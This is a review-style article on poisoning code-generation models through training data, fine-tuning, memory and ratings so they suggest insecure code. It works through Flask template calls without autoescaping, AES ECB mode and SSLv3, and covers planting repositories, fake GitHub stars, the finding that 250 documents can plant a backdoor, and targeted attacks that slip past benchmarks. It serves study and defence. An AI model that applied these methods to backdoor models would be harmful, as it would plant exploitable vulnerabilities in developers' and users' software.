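# Poisoning code-generation models to suggest insecure or malicious code

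## What it means to poison a code model

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. It may finish a programmer's line in an editor, answer requests in a chat, or work as a coding agent, which also reads files, runs commands and installs software. Poisoning such a model means tampering with its training data, the finished model, or the material it reads while working, so that it writes the code an attacker wants. That code may contain a security hole, do something malicious, or use a package or web address that the attacker controls. Code models are vulnerable because they learn largely from public repositories, documentation and forum posts, which almost anyone can add to.

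### How a code model learns

A developer first pretrains the model on a very large collection of code and text. The developer splits the collection into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real next token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all the tokens xᵢ in the collection. That sum measures how well the model predicts what programmers wrote, regardless of whether the code was any good.

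Suppose a thousand files contain the same kind of function, and 900 of them finish it with a safe call and 100 with an unsafe one. Training loss is lowest when the model gives the safe call a probability of 0.9 and the unsafe one 0.1. If someone publishes another 500 files with the unsafe call, the best prediction becomes 0.6 for the safe call and 0.4 for the unsafe one. Real models also generalise from one context to another, but the added files shift their predictions in the same direction.

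Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data of one recent model. The data includes GitHub code in 370 programming languages, pull requests (proposed changes to a project, with the discussion around them) and pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Whole repositories alone supplied about 600 billion tokens, far more than people could read. The model also learned to fill gaps in the middle of a file, a skill required for autocompletion in an editor.

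Much of this happens in midtraining, the stage between general pretraining and final fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe for it. In a run of 500 billion tokens, about 205 billion came from pull requests and their linked issues, 101 billion from whole repositories and 50 billion from records of agents at work.

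The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour: instructions with good answers, or records of agents that completed their tasks. Developers check these examples more than the earlier training data. Qwen Team had an agent run proposed code, discarded what failed, and filtered some of the answers for security. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer's algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. For programming, success usually means that the code passes tests, but a function can pass every test of its intended behaviour and still have a security hole.

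So a model trained on open-source code learns insecure practices as well as secure ones, as *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out. An experiment by Asare and colleagues, described in the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), provides more direct evidence. They took places where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs and asked GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, to continue from there. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the later fix, though less consistently than a human developer would.

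Models also copy from their prompts. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models on tasks that involved loading data from YAML, a common format for configuration files. The Python prompt happened to import an unsafe loader, and 80% of the working answers were insecure, mostly because the model used that loader. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none of the working answers were insecure.

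### The wrong template call

Several attack papers, including *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), test the same case. A programmer is building a website with Flask, a Python web framework, and has half-written a function that shows a visitor's profile page. The page comes from a template, an HTML file with gaps for details such as the visitor's name. A clean model suggests filling the gaps with Flask's own function, `render_template`, while a poisoned model suggests opening the file and passing its text to `jinja2.Template(...).render(...)`.

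Flask uses Jinja2 as its template engine, so both suggestions use the same software. Both run without error and can produce the same page for a visitor named Maria.

They differ in escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as < and >, with codes that a browser displays as ordinary text. According to Flask's *Templates* documentation, escaping is on for HTML files that go through `render_template`. According to Jinja's *API*, it is off by default for a template object that a programmer creates directly, a practice the same page advises against. If a visitor enters a short script instead of a name, Flask's function shows it as harmless text, but the direct call puts it into the page unchanged, and the browser of anyone who opens the page runs it.

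This is cross-site scripting, number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types, which MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-79* explains that such a script can read the cookies that keep a user logged in and send them to an attacker. The damage ranges from annoyance to complete account takeover. Cross-site scripting ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before.

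*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a second danger of the direct call, server-side template injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of the template and runs on the website's server. In the profile function, the template comes from a file and the visitor supplies only a value to fill a gap in it, so the relevant danger is cross-site scripting.

A programmer might accept the suggestion partly because honest programmers write the same thing. In *Turning on Jinja autoescaping when using Template() directly*, Willison (2020), an experienced Python developer, admits that Jinja's default "frequently catches me out". He fixes it by adding one argument, `autoescape=True`. To catch the poisoned line, a reviewer has to know the library's default and notice that the argument is missing. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs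 via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that the secure and insecure versions are both valid and fit their context, and differ only in their security guarantees.

### Terms

The payload is the insecure or malicious code that the attacker wants the model to produce. In this example, it is the direct template call. An attacker can get a model to produce the payload in three ways.

Data poisoning means planting crafted examples in the data on which somebody else trains a model. The attacker might publish Flask projects that contain the payload and wait for a developer to collect them. Model poisoning means altering a model's weights directly, usually by fine-tuning it on crafted examples, and then distributing the result. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who runs the training. A data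 poisoner can't be sure that the examples will survive the victim's filters, while a model poisoner controls the whole procedure and can check that the attack works before distributing the model. Context poisoning plants material that the model reads while it works, such as stored notes on a user's coding preferences, and doesn't change the weights. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that planting such notes made generated code less secure in every language and model it tested.

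A trigger is the feature of a prompt, or of the code around it, that makes a poisoned model produce the payload. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the trigger is present. Clean-prompt poisoning has no special trigger phrase and takes effect on ordinary requests of a chosen kind, such as requests for a Flask function that renders a page. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for such cases because the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged.

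The distinction between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), which introduced an attack named CodeBreaker, tried two triggers, a random line of code and the line importing `render_template` from Flask. Programmers who render pages with Flask would typically write the second line anyway, and so supply the trigger themselves. Terminology also varies. Yan and colleagues contrast "backdoor" attacks with "poisoning" attacks, using "poisoning" to mean the clean-prompt kind.

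Static analysis checks code for known bad patterns without running it. Semgrep, a widely used static analysis tool, has a rule for the direct Jinja2 call. When Aghakhani and colleagues applied that rule to training files that contained the payload openly, it caught every one. But such tools find only what their rules describe. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test on Copilot's code in which the analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 74%.

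The attack success rate is the share of relevant prompts on which the model produces the payload. Interpreting it requires knowing how many suggestions were drawn per prompt, because researchers often count a prompt as a success if even one suggestion is insecure. In the simplest attack that Aghakhani and colleagues ran on a model with 350 million weights, the rate was 41.9% with ten suggestions per prompt and 56.9% with fifty, averaged over four vulnerabilities and several stages of training.

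Those two figures suggest that the attack works often in some cases and hardly ever in others. If every suggestion had the same independent chance p of being insecure, the chance of at least one insecure suggestion in k would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A rate of 41.9% at ten suggestions would then imply a p of about 5% and a rate of about 93% at fifty, but the measured rate rose far less.

### Insecure code without an attacker

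Unpoisoned models often write insecure code, so an attack has to be judged by how much it adds to what they already produce. The best recent measurement for single functions comes from Santos de Moura and colleagues, who tested 32 models dating from February 2024 to August 2026. They used CWEval, a set of 119 tasks in five programming languages that covers 31 weakness types. Each task involves an operation where a security mistake is possible, and none of the prompts mentions security. The researchers drew 100 answers per task from each model, for a total of 380,800 programs. They ran each program once against tests of what it should do and once against an input designed to exploit the weakness.

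The newest flagship models of the seven families in the study produced working but insecure code in 13% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) of single answers. GPT-5.6 Sol improved clearly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did so in 30%. Two weaknesses, which let an attacker forge log entries or tamper with a web server's response headers, remained in nearly all the working code of almost every model.

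Coding agents do worse on harder material. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, again without mentioning security. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them on security, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%. These rates don't represent everyday programming, because the researchers started from code known to have had vulnerabilities and favoured the harder cases. The 13% to 28% range is probably too high for everyday work as well, since every CWEval task offers a chance to make a security mistake and much ordinary code does not.

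Neither set of figures can be compared directly with an attack success rate. Both count single answers across many weaknesses, whereas the 41.9% above is the share of prompts with at least one bad suggestion in ten, for weaknesses the attacker picked. The fair baseline for an attack is the same model before poisoning, given the same prompts and the same number of suggestions.

The starting point matters a great deal, as cross-site scripting shows. On the CWEval tasks for that weakness, GPT-5.6 Sol's working answers were never insecure, while Qwen's models stayed at the maximum rate. An attacker who wanted this weakness would have everything to gain from poisoning the first model and almost nothing from poisoning the second. (Several of the benchmark's weakness types rest on only one or two tasks, so this is no forecast of how either model would handle a Flask template.)

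Poisoning a code model lets an attacker choose which weakness it suggests and in what kind of program, so the attacker later knows what to look for in other people's software. An unpoisoned model also makes mistakes, but where they occur is an accident of its training.

### Timeline

Published attacks began with autocompletion in 2020 and had reached coding agents by 2026. The main works named so far, with the one that started the field, are:

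- 2020: Roei Schuster and colleagues, *You Autocomplete Me*
- January 2023: Aghakhani and colleagues, *TrojanPuzzle*
- June 2024: *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (CodeBreaker)
- July 2026: *Beware What You Autocomplete*
- July 2026: *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*
- November 2026: Yan and colleagues, on scanning models for poison

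## How planted code gets into training data, and how much is needed

An attacker who poisons training data controls what they publish online but has little control over what happens to it next. The model's developer decides which repositories to collect, which files and near-duplicates to remove, and how often the model sees what remains. Uploading an already poisoned model to a public hub avoids these steps. Researchers who measure poisoning usually avoid them too, by putting crafted examples straight into the training set. Their counts cover only examples that reach the training set, so a real attacker would probably have to publish more.

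### Routes into the data

The easiest route is the attacker's own repository, where nobody else has to approve the code. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists pull requests to popular projects and snippets on developer forums. A maintainer has to accept a pull request, but the code is then part of a project that other people trust. The request may also become training data, as many did in NVIDIA's midtraining run. If a model developer collects rejected requests too, the code can enter the training data even when the maintainer refuses it.

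Forum answers and package documentation can reach a model through web crawls such as Common Crawl, which the Qwen Team used. Anyone can publish a package and write its documentation, and for a little-used library those pages may be most of the training data about it. As an example of how much editable web text an attacker could reach, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set.

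Planted code can also enter through fine-tuning data, including instruction datasets shared online and records of agents at work. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less. Agent records allow a less direct attack. Models copy insecure patterns from the code in their context, as the YAML test showed, so an agent that works in a poisoned repository may reproduce the payload. If the task's tests pass, a developer may treat the record as a success and train on it.

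### Publication and removal

Malicious repositories are easy to publish in bulk. Orchid (2026), in *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, found a copy of one of Orchid's own projects that kept its history and listed Orchid as a contributor, but had a link to a zip archive added to the readme. Orchid then used a script to find about 10,000 repositories with the same pattern, all from different contributors. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, reports another campaign, aimed at gamers, that created a new malicious repository every 30 seconds. Both campaigns were meant to get people to download malware, and neither account suggests that the operators were targeting training data.

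GitHub does remove such repositories, but slowly. It took about six weeks to act on the two that Orchid reported. Removal protects a model only if it happens before the model's developer copies the repository, and a training set may keep code long after the original is deleted. A website project that calls Jinja2 directly is also much harder to object to than a Trojan, since legitimate projects do the same.

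### Stars and what they buy

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) wrote in *You Autocomplete Me* that developers of autocompletion models typically chose repositories by their stars, the bookmarks GitHub users add to show approval. At the time, 600 stars were enough to put a Python project among the top 5,000. That threshold no longer applies, but the buying and selling of stars has grown since.

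*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest measurement of fake stars. Its detector looks for accounts that star one repository and then become inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories within a short period. In records from July 2019 to December 2024, it flagged 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns and 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 2% of the 326 million stars in GitHub's public event archive. In a malware campaign already known to involve fake stars, it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Fake-star activity surged in 2024, and most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware repositories. Sellers usually offer batches of 50 or 100, so the 600 stars of 2020 would have taken six to twelve purchases.

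The practice continued in 2026. Antipov describes a campaign involving hundreds of thousands of deceptive stars. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine new accounts that posted fake installers for AI tools within two hours in November. They were part of a wave that used bought stars to reach GitHub's popular lists. Checking other signs of an established project would not help a developer much either. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm Island into 88 repositories whose operators had faked the forks and commit histories as well as the stars.

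Fake stars may affect people less than they affect selection scripts. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought stars for randomly chosen repositories of new Python packages and reported no impact on downloads. He et al. found that fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months. But fake stars could still help get a repository into a training set if the developer's script selects by star count.

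An attacker may not need stars to get code into a very large collection, though. According to Ye and colleagues, The Stack, an open training set, holds 3 terabytes of code from 30 million GitHub repositories. A collection of that size includes many repositories far below the 5,000 with the most stars. The Stack contains permissively licensed code, and an attacker can release their own code under a permissive licence.

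Model developers' technical reports only outline how they select training data. Qwen Team and NVIDIA give source lists and token totals, but an outsider can't tell from these whether a particular repository was included. An attacker might still find out once the model is trained, since Schuster and colleagues note that auditing it can reveal whether a repository was in its training data.

### Filtering, deduplication and sampling

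A filter that discards files with syntax errors will catch carelessly written poison, so Schuster and colleagues kept their files syntactically correct. They let the files' functionality break, because training files don't have to run. Automatic formatting may not help either. The triggers that Ye and colleagues designed are unusual but legitimate ways of writing ordinary code, such as a `while` loop where most programmers would write `for`, and formatters don't change them.

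Static analysis is more promising when the payload is in plain view. For example, Semgrep has a rule that flags the direct Jinja2 call. Applying this rule to a whole collection would also remove files that contain the same mistake by accident, but losing them would not harm the model. However, the developer needs a rule for whichever weakness the attacker chose. Running the code is less useful because an insecure function usually still works.

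Deduplication removes repeated files. Exact deduplication computes a fingerprint of each file and keeps one file per fingerprint, so it misses copies that differ by even one character. Near-duplicate removal compares runs of tokens and drops files that share most of them with another file. It would remove most of the code in the copied repositories that Orchid found. It could also remove the poisoned files of Schuster and colleagues, who inserted lines into existing files, if the developer keeps the original instead of the altered copy. But near-duplicate removal compares whole files, and a payload may be only one line, so it can miss a payload repeated across files that are otherwise different.

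Developers have reason to deduplicate training data even without the threat of poisoning, because repeated documents can make a model perform worse. In one experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens. At the most damaging number of repeats, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repeats using about two-thirds of the computing power. The same paper notes that developers are now short of pretraining data, which raises the risk that some repetition remains.

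Sampling comes last. The developer decides how much of each source to include, so a planted file may drop out by chance or pass through the model several times. If an attacker publishes u files, a fraction s of them survives, and the model sees each survivor r times on average, the model meets poison u × s × r times. With 2,500 files, one in ten surviving and one pass over the data, that makes 250. (Several passes over one file need not teach a model as much as several different files.)

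### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to describe poison mainly as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, let their attacker poison 0.1% of it. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier work had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

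Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens, so the payload was gibberish rather than code. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

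The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the arithmetic for the largest model is:

- poisoned tokens: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000
- all training tokens: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion
- share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the model with 600 million weights. The share fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked equally well.

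If poisoned documents had to make up 0.1% of the training tokens, an attacker would need about 7,100 documents of this length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest, so bigger training sets would offer protection. But if 250 documents are enough at either size, a bigger training set just gives the attacker more places to put them. At the rate Antipov reports, an attacker would need a little over two hours for 250 repositories. The experiment stops at 260 billion tokens, however, and Qwen Team's repositories alone supplied more than twice as many, so it is only a reasonable guess that the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale.

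One possible reason for the result is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. The trigger also hardly ever occurs in clean text, so training on clean documents does little to undo what the model learned to produce after it. For general damage to a model, however, the poisoned share of the training data is a natural measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds gibberish or unexpected French as a set share of tokens and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting clean text.

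Souly and colleagues also tried a subtler payload. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% (roughly 300 to 15,000 samples over the whole run), success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. In a variation with a low learning rate and batches of 1,024 samples made up entirely of poison, the model needed about four such batches, or some 4,100 samples, to learn the behaviour well. Concentrating poison in a few batches gives the model fewer separate updates to learn from, which may partly explain the higher number. The figure of 250 applies to a gibberish payload spread thinly through the training data, and other payloads may need more.

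Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo switched to German in more than 80% of triggered answers, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was poisoned to comply with harmful requests, the researchers fitted the attack success rate to the formula 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β), where n is the total number of examples and β is the number poisoned. Under this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the near-flat trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it raised the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90.

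None of these experiments tracked a backdoor through the full training of a commercial model. When the researchers fine-tuned the models that switched to German to answer German questions in English, the backdoor nearly disappeared from Pythia and weakened sharply in GPT-3.5-turbo. But that training directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose it.

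### Choosing which samples to poison

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker needs fewer poisoned samples if they are chosen well. They poisoned CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, on three tasks: judging whether a function is defective, judging whether two functions do the same thing, and repairing a faulty function. The payload was a false "not defective" or "not the same" in the first two tasks, and in the third it was a patch, identical every time, that contained an infinite loop. The table compares random choice with their selection method for two triggers, an `if` statement that never runs and a renamed function. Each rate is based on one output per input.

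| Task and trigger | Poisoned samples | Unpoisoned model | Random choice | Selected samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, dead `if` | 21 of 21,854 (0.1%) | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| Defects, renamed function | 21 of 21,854 (0.1%) | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Same function, dead `if` | 80 of 80,000 (0.1%) | 8.2% | 60.2% | 93.6% |
| Same function, renamed function | 56 of 80,000 (0.07%) | 8.0% | 22.7% | 77.5% |
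| Repair, dead `if` | 93 of 46,680 (0.2%) | close to 0% | 57.8% | 84.8% |
| Repair, renamed function | 93 of 46,680 (0.2%) | close to 0% | 50.7% | 87.7% |

The defect results make the poisoning look more effective than it was, because the unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer more than half the time. The repair results are easier to attribute to the poisoning, since an unpoisoned model has almost no chance of producing the exact patch.

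Selecting which samples to poison made a large difference only when there were few of them. With 116 samples instead of 93, random choice reached 97.9% on repair with the dead `if`, and with 140 the two methods were within a percentage point. Results near the threshold also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 points for random choice at 93 samples. An attacker gets one attempt at a given training run, so the selection method's steadier results in most of the repair tests may matter as much as its higher average. The attacker also doesn't need a copy of the victim's model. On defect detection, choosing samples with a different model (CodeT5 for CodeBERT, or the reverse) lowered results by at most 3 points. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about a point of the unpoisoned model's, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

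### From gibberish to insecure code

These results make it plausible that a few hundred files could plant a backdoor in a code model, but they don't show that 250 would be enough to make it suggest an insecure Flask function. Gibberish is a complete breakdown of the model's output, while an insecure suggestion has to fit the surrounding code and differ from the safe version in perhaps one call. Souly and colleagues count inserting vulnerable code among the more complex changes, and leave open whether complex behaviour needs more data. Lee and colleagues did get a model to write an attacker's code, but it was the same patch every time, and the model was far smaller than those programmers use today.

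Competition from clean code probably matters more. Suppose 250 poisoned files all contain a trigger that appears nowhere else. The payload then follows the trigger every time it appears in training, however much other text there is. Clean-prompt poisoning has no such trigger, so the poisoned files compete with every clean file that does the same job. If 10,000 clean files render a Flask page safely, the best prediction after training gives the payload a probability of 250 ÷ 10,250, or 2.4%. With only 100 clean files, the probability is 250 ÷ 350, or 71%. These figures are idealised, but the relevant measure is the poisoned files' share of similar code, which can be large even when their share of the whole training set is tiny.

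The same problem affects triggers that programmers write themselves, such as CodeBreaker's line importing `render_template`. Because such a line is common, it activates the attack often, but the training data also contains many clean files in which safe code follows it. An attacker who targets a rarely used library has far fewer clean files to outnumber, but fewer programmers would see the suggestion.

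## Making a model prefer an insecure option

To make a model suggest insecure code, an attacker has to outweigh the clean training code that does the same job. This is easiest when the secure and insecure versions differ by a single word or number, and Schuster and colleagues started with such cases in 2020. They attacked two autocompletion models. One used GPT-2, a transformer with a little over 100 million weights. The other, Pythia, used an older type of neural network called an LSTM and is unrelated to the open model of the same name that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Both autocompletion models are now outdated, but Aghakhani and colleagues used the method as the starting point for their own attacks.

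### Three plausible mistakes

The attacker needs a point in ordinary code where a developer has to make a security choice, and an insecure option that would not look out of place there. This option is the payload, which Schuster and colleagues call the "bait", and they tried three different baits.

One insecure option was the ECB mode of the cipher AES. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and the mode, which the programmer has to choose, determines how it treats successive blocks. In ECB mode it encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical ciphertext and patterns in the data stay visible. In CBC mode, a common alternative, each block's ciphertext also depends on the block before it. To anyone who isn't a cryptographer, `MODE_ECB` and `MODE_CBC` are just similar abbreviations, and some programmers choose ECB even when no attacker has influenced them.

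Another was SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. An attacker who intercepts an SSLv3 connection can steal login details. The option names in Python's library make it easy to choose SSLv3 by mistake. The most common option at the time, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, selects the newer TLS and excludes SSLv2 and SSLv3, despite its name. `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` looks almost the same, and it is common in older code because parts of the library used it by default until 2016.

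The last insecure option was a low iteration count in password-based encryption. A program that turns a password into an encryption key runs a hash function many times to slow down password guessing. The paper cites guidance from 2010 that recommends at least 1,000 iterations. If a developer accepts 10 iterations where the code should have 10,000, an attacker needs only a thousandth of the computation for each guess, and the developer will notice at most that the program runs a little faster.

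### Bad, good and unrelated examples

The researchers searched public repositories for lines where developers make the choice, such as lines that name an AES mode. They inserted these lines into ordinary Python files and changed the option to the insecure one, which produced a set of bad examples called B. An untargeted attack, which aims at every user of the model, can use B alone if the payload is an iteration count.

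Programmers write ECB and SSLv3 as attributes of a library module, as in `AES.MODE_ECB`. A model that has seen hundreds of poisoned files might learn to suggest ECB after every `AES.`, even where the programmer wants something unrelated, such as the block size. For these two options, the researchers therefore added a further set of files, U, that use other attributes of the same module. When they left U out of one attack on GPT-2, the accuracy of the model's first suggestion for other AES attributes fell from 21% to 0%.

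A targeted attack is meant to work only for one project, company or developer. For this attack, the researchers put text that identifies the target into every bad example, such as the line that imports the project's own module. They also added a set G of good examples, which lack the identifying text and contain the secure option.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of G. Suppose the clean training data has 100 files that choose an AES mode, and ten of them use ECB. After the attacker adds 800 bad examples, ECB is the answer in 810 of 900 files. A model could then do well by suggesting ECB to everyone, so training does little to teach it the connection with the import line. If the attacker also adds 800 good examples, ECB is the answer in 810 of 1,700 files, and a model that ignores the import line is wrong about half the time. A model that uses the line can suggest ECB with near certainty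 in the target's files and give it a probability of only 10 in 900, or 1.1%, elsewhere. That is lower than the 10% the clean data alone would have given, so a targeted attack can make the model safer for everyone except the target.

Each set usually had 800 files, and each attack used 800 to 2,400 files in total. The researchers made all the sets from the same 800 originals and inserted the lines in the same places, so a bad example and its good counterpart were nearly identical except for the identifying line and the option. The clean training data came from 2,800 of the most-starred Python repositories on GitHub.

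To measure the effect, they took files from other repositories, inserted lines that require the choice, and recorded how often the model ranked the insecure option first. This amounts to an attack success rate with one suggestion per prompt. They also reported how often the insecure option was in the top five, but that figure is not very informative for GPT-2, because ECB was already in the top five in every file before the attack, and SSLv3 in 91%.

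### Poisoning the finished model

In the model-poisoning experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a trained model on the poisoned files and scored it only on the inserted choices. They attacked ten repositories individually and also ran untargeted attacks. The table shows how often the model ranked the insecure option first after the attack. Before the attack, it did so in at most 3.4% of files.

| Model and insecure option | Untargeted attack, all files | Targeted attack, target's files | Targeted attack, other files |
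|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 93.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 100.0% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.1% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 92.7% | 58.2% | 3.3% |

Pythia could not learn the iteration count because it predicts only attributes. The targeted attacks on GPT-2 were weaker than the untargeted ones but affected almost nothing outside the target. There, the average probability GPT-2 gave to ECB fell from 7.7% to 0.3%, much as in the made-up example. GPT-2's general accuracy, or how often the right attribute was among its top five suggestions, fell from 92.7% to between 91.1% and 92.4%.

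Three case studies used files in which real developers had made the choice. The targets were basicRAT (a remote-control program written for research), a NetEase music downloader, and Remi (a library for building web interfaces). Targeted model poisoning raised GPT-2's confidence in the insecure option from 6% or less to 100% for ECB in the first two targets and 98.2% for SSLv3 in Remi. In other repositories, confidence in the insecure option fell from between 5% and 12% to below 1%, although that comparison used only four files for each option. Top-five accuracy dropped by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

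A confidence of 100% would not necessarily make a developer suspicious, since clean models assign the same confidence to routine code such as `import numpy as np`. The case studies count only the first choice in each file because GPT-2 tended to repeat the developer's earlier choice. A developer who accepted ECB in the encryption function would therefore probably see it suggested again in the decryption function, where the mode has to match.

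### Poisoning the training data

For data poisoning, the researchers added the poisoned files to the training set and trained new models on the full set. They used one model of each type for all the untargeted attacks. Each figure for targeted attacks in the table comes from three repositories. Before the attack, the models again ranked the insecure option first in under 4% of files.

| Model and insecure option | Untargeted attack, all files | Targeted attack, target's files | Targeted attack, other files |
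|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 39.5% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

The untargeted attacks on GPT-2 worked nearly as well as before, and general accuracy did not fall for either model. Targeting was much less precise. An attack on one repository's iteration count made the insecure option GPT-2's first suggestion in 37.7% of that repository's files, but also in 25.4% of files from other repositories. This happened even though the researchers had strengthened the attack for GPT-2 by using 3,000 bad and 3,000 good examples per target and repeating the identifying line many times.

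The difference in training probably explains the leak. During model poisoning, GPT-2 trained on the poisoned files five times and learned only from the choices that mattered to the attacker. During data poisoning, it trained on them once and had to predict every token, so the connection between the identifying line and the insecure option was a tiny part of what it learned. An attacker who can only publish files may therefore find it fairly easy to make a model worse for everybody but hard to target one company alone.

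Attackers can also shift a model's preference through user ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which poisoned feedback teaches a model to favour Python web requests with certificate checks turned off, so the program can't verify that it has reached the right server. When researchers had the poisoned model choose between a secure and an insecure version, it chose the insecure one 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from random choice. The model's general ability hardly changed.

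### Failing for one project only

To single out a target, an attacker needs text that appears near the top of the target's files and almost nowhere else. The position matters because these models read only what comes before the programmer's cursor. The text could be a copyright notice that begins all of a company's files, or an email address that a developer puts in every file. In one project that Schuster and colleagues examined, an author line with such an address appeared in 92% of the files and in none of 1,000 files from elsewhere.

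Few projects are that uniform. In a set of more than 200 repositories, three pieces of identifying text covered over half of the files in 60% of the repositories, or in 50% if the attacker could not use comments. The identifying text can also be inconspicuous. Files in basicRAT began with a standard comment about text encoding, two line breaks and an empty comment. About 0.1% of repositories had this layout, and about 2% contain code that chooses an AES mode. If the two are unrelated, only about 2 in 100,000 other repositories would have both.

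The identifying text works as a trigger, but the attacker never has to put it in a prompt because the target's own developers habitually do so. The untargeted version has no trigger and is a case of clean-prompt poisoning.

Ordinary benchmarks miss a targeted attack because their problems don't contain the text that identifies the target. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, tests whether functions give the right results, and none of its problems would include a particular company's copyright notice. Even a security test on real projects could be misleading. Suppose that, after the targeted model-poisoning attack on GPT-2, a tester checks encryption code from 2,800 repositories, one of which is the target. The model's average confidence in ECB would be 73.1% in the target and 0.3% in the other 2,799, or 0.33% overall. It was about 7.7% before the attack, so the tester would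 conclude that the model had become safer.

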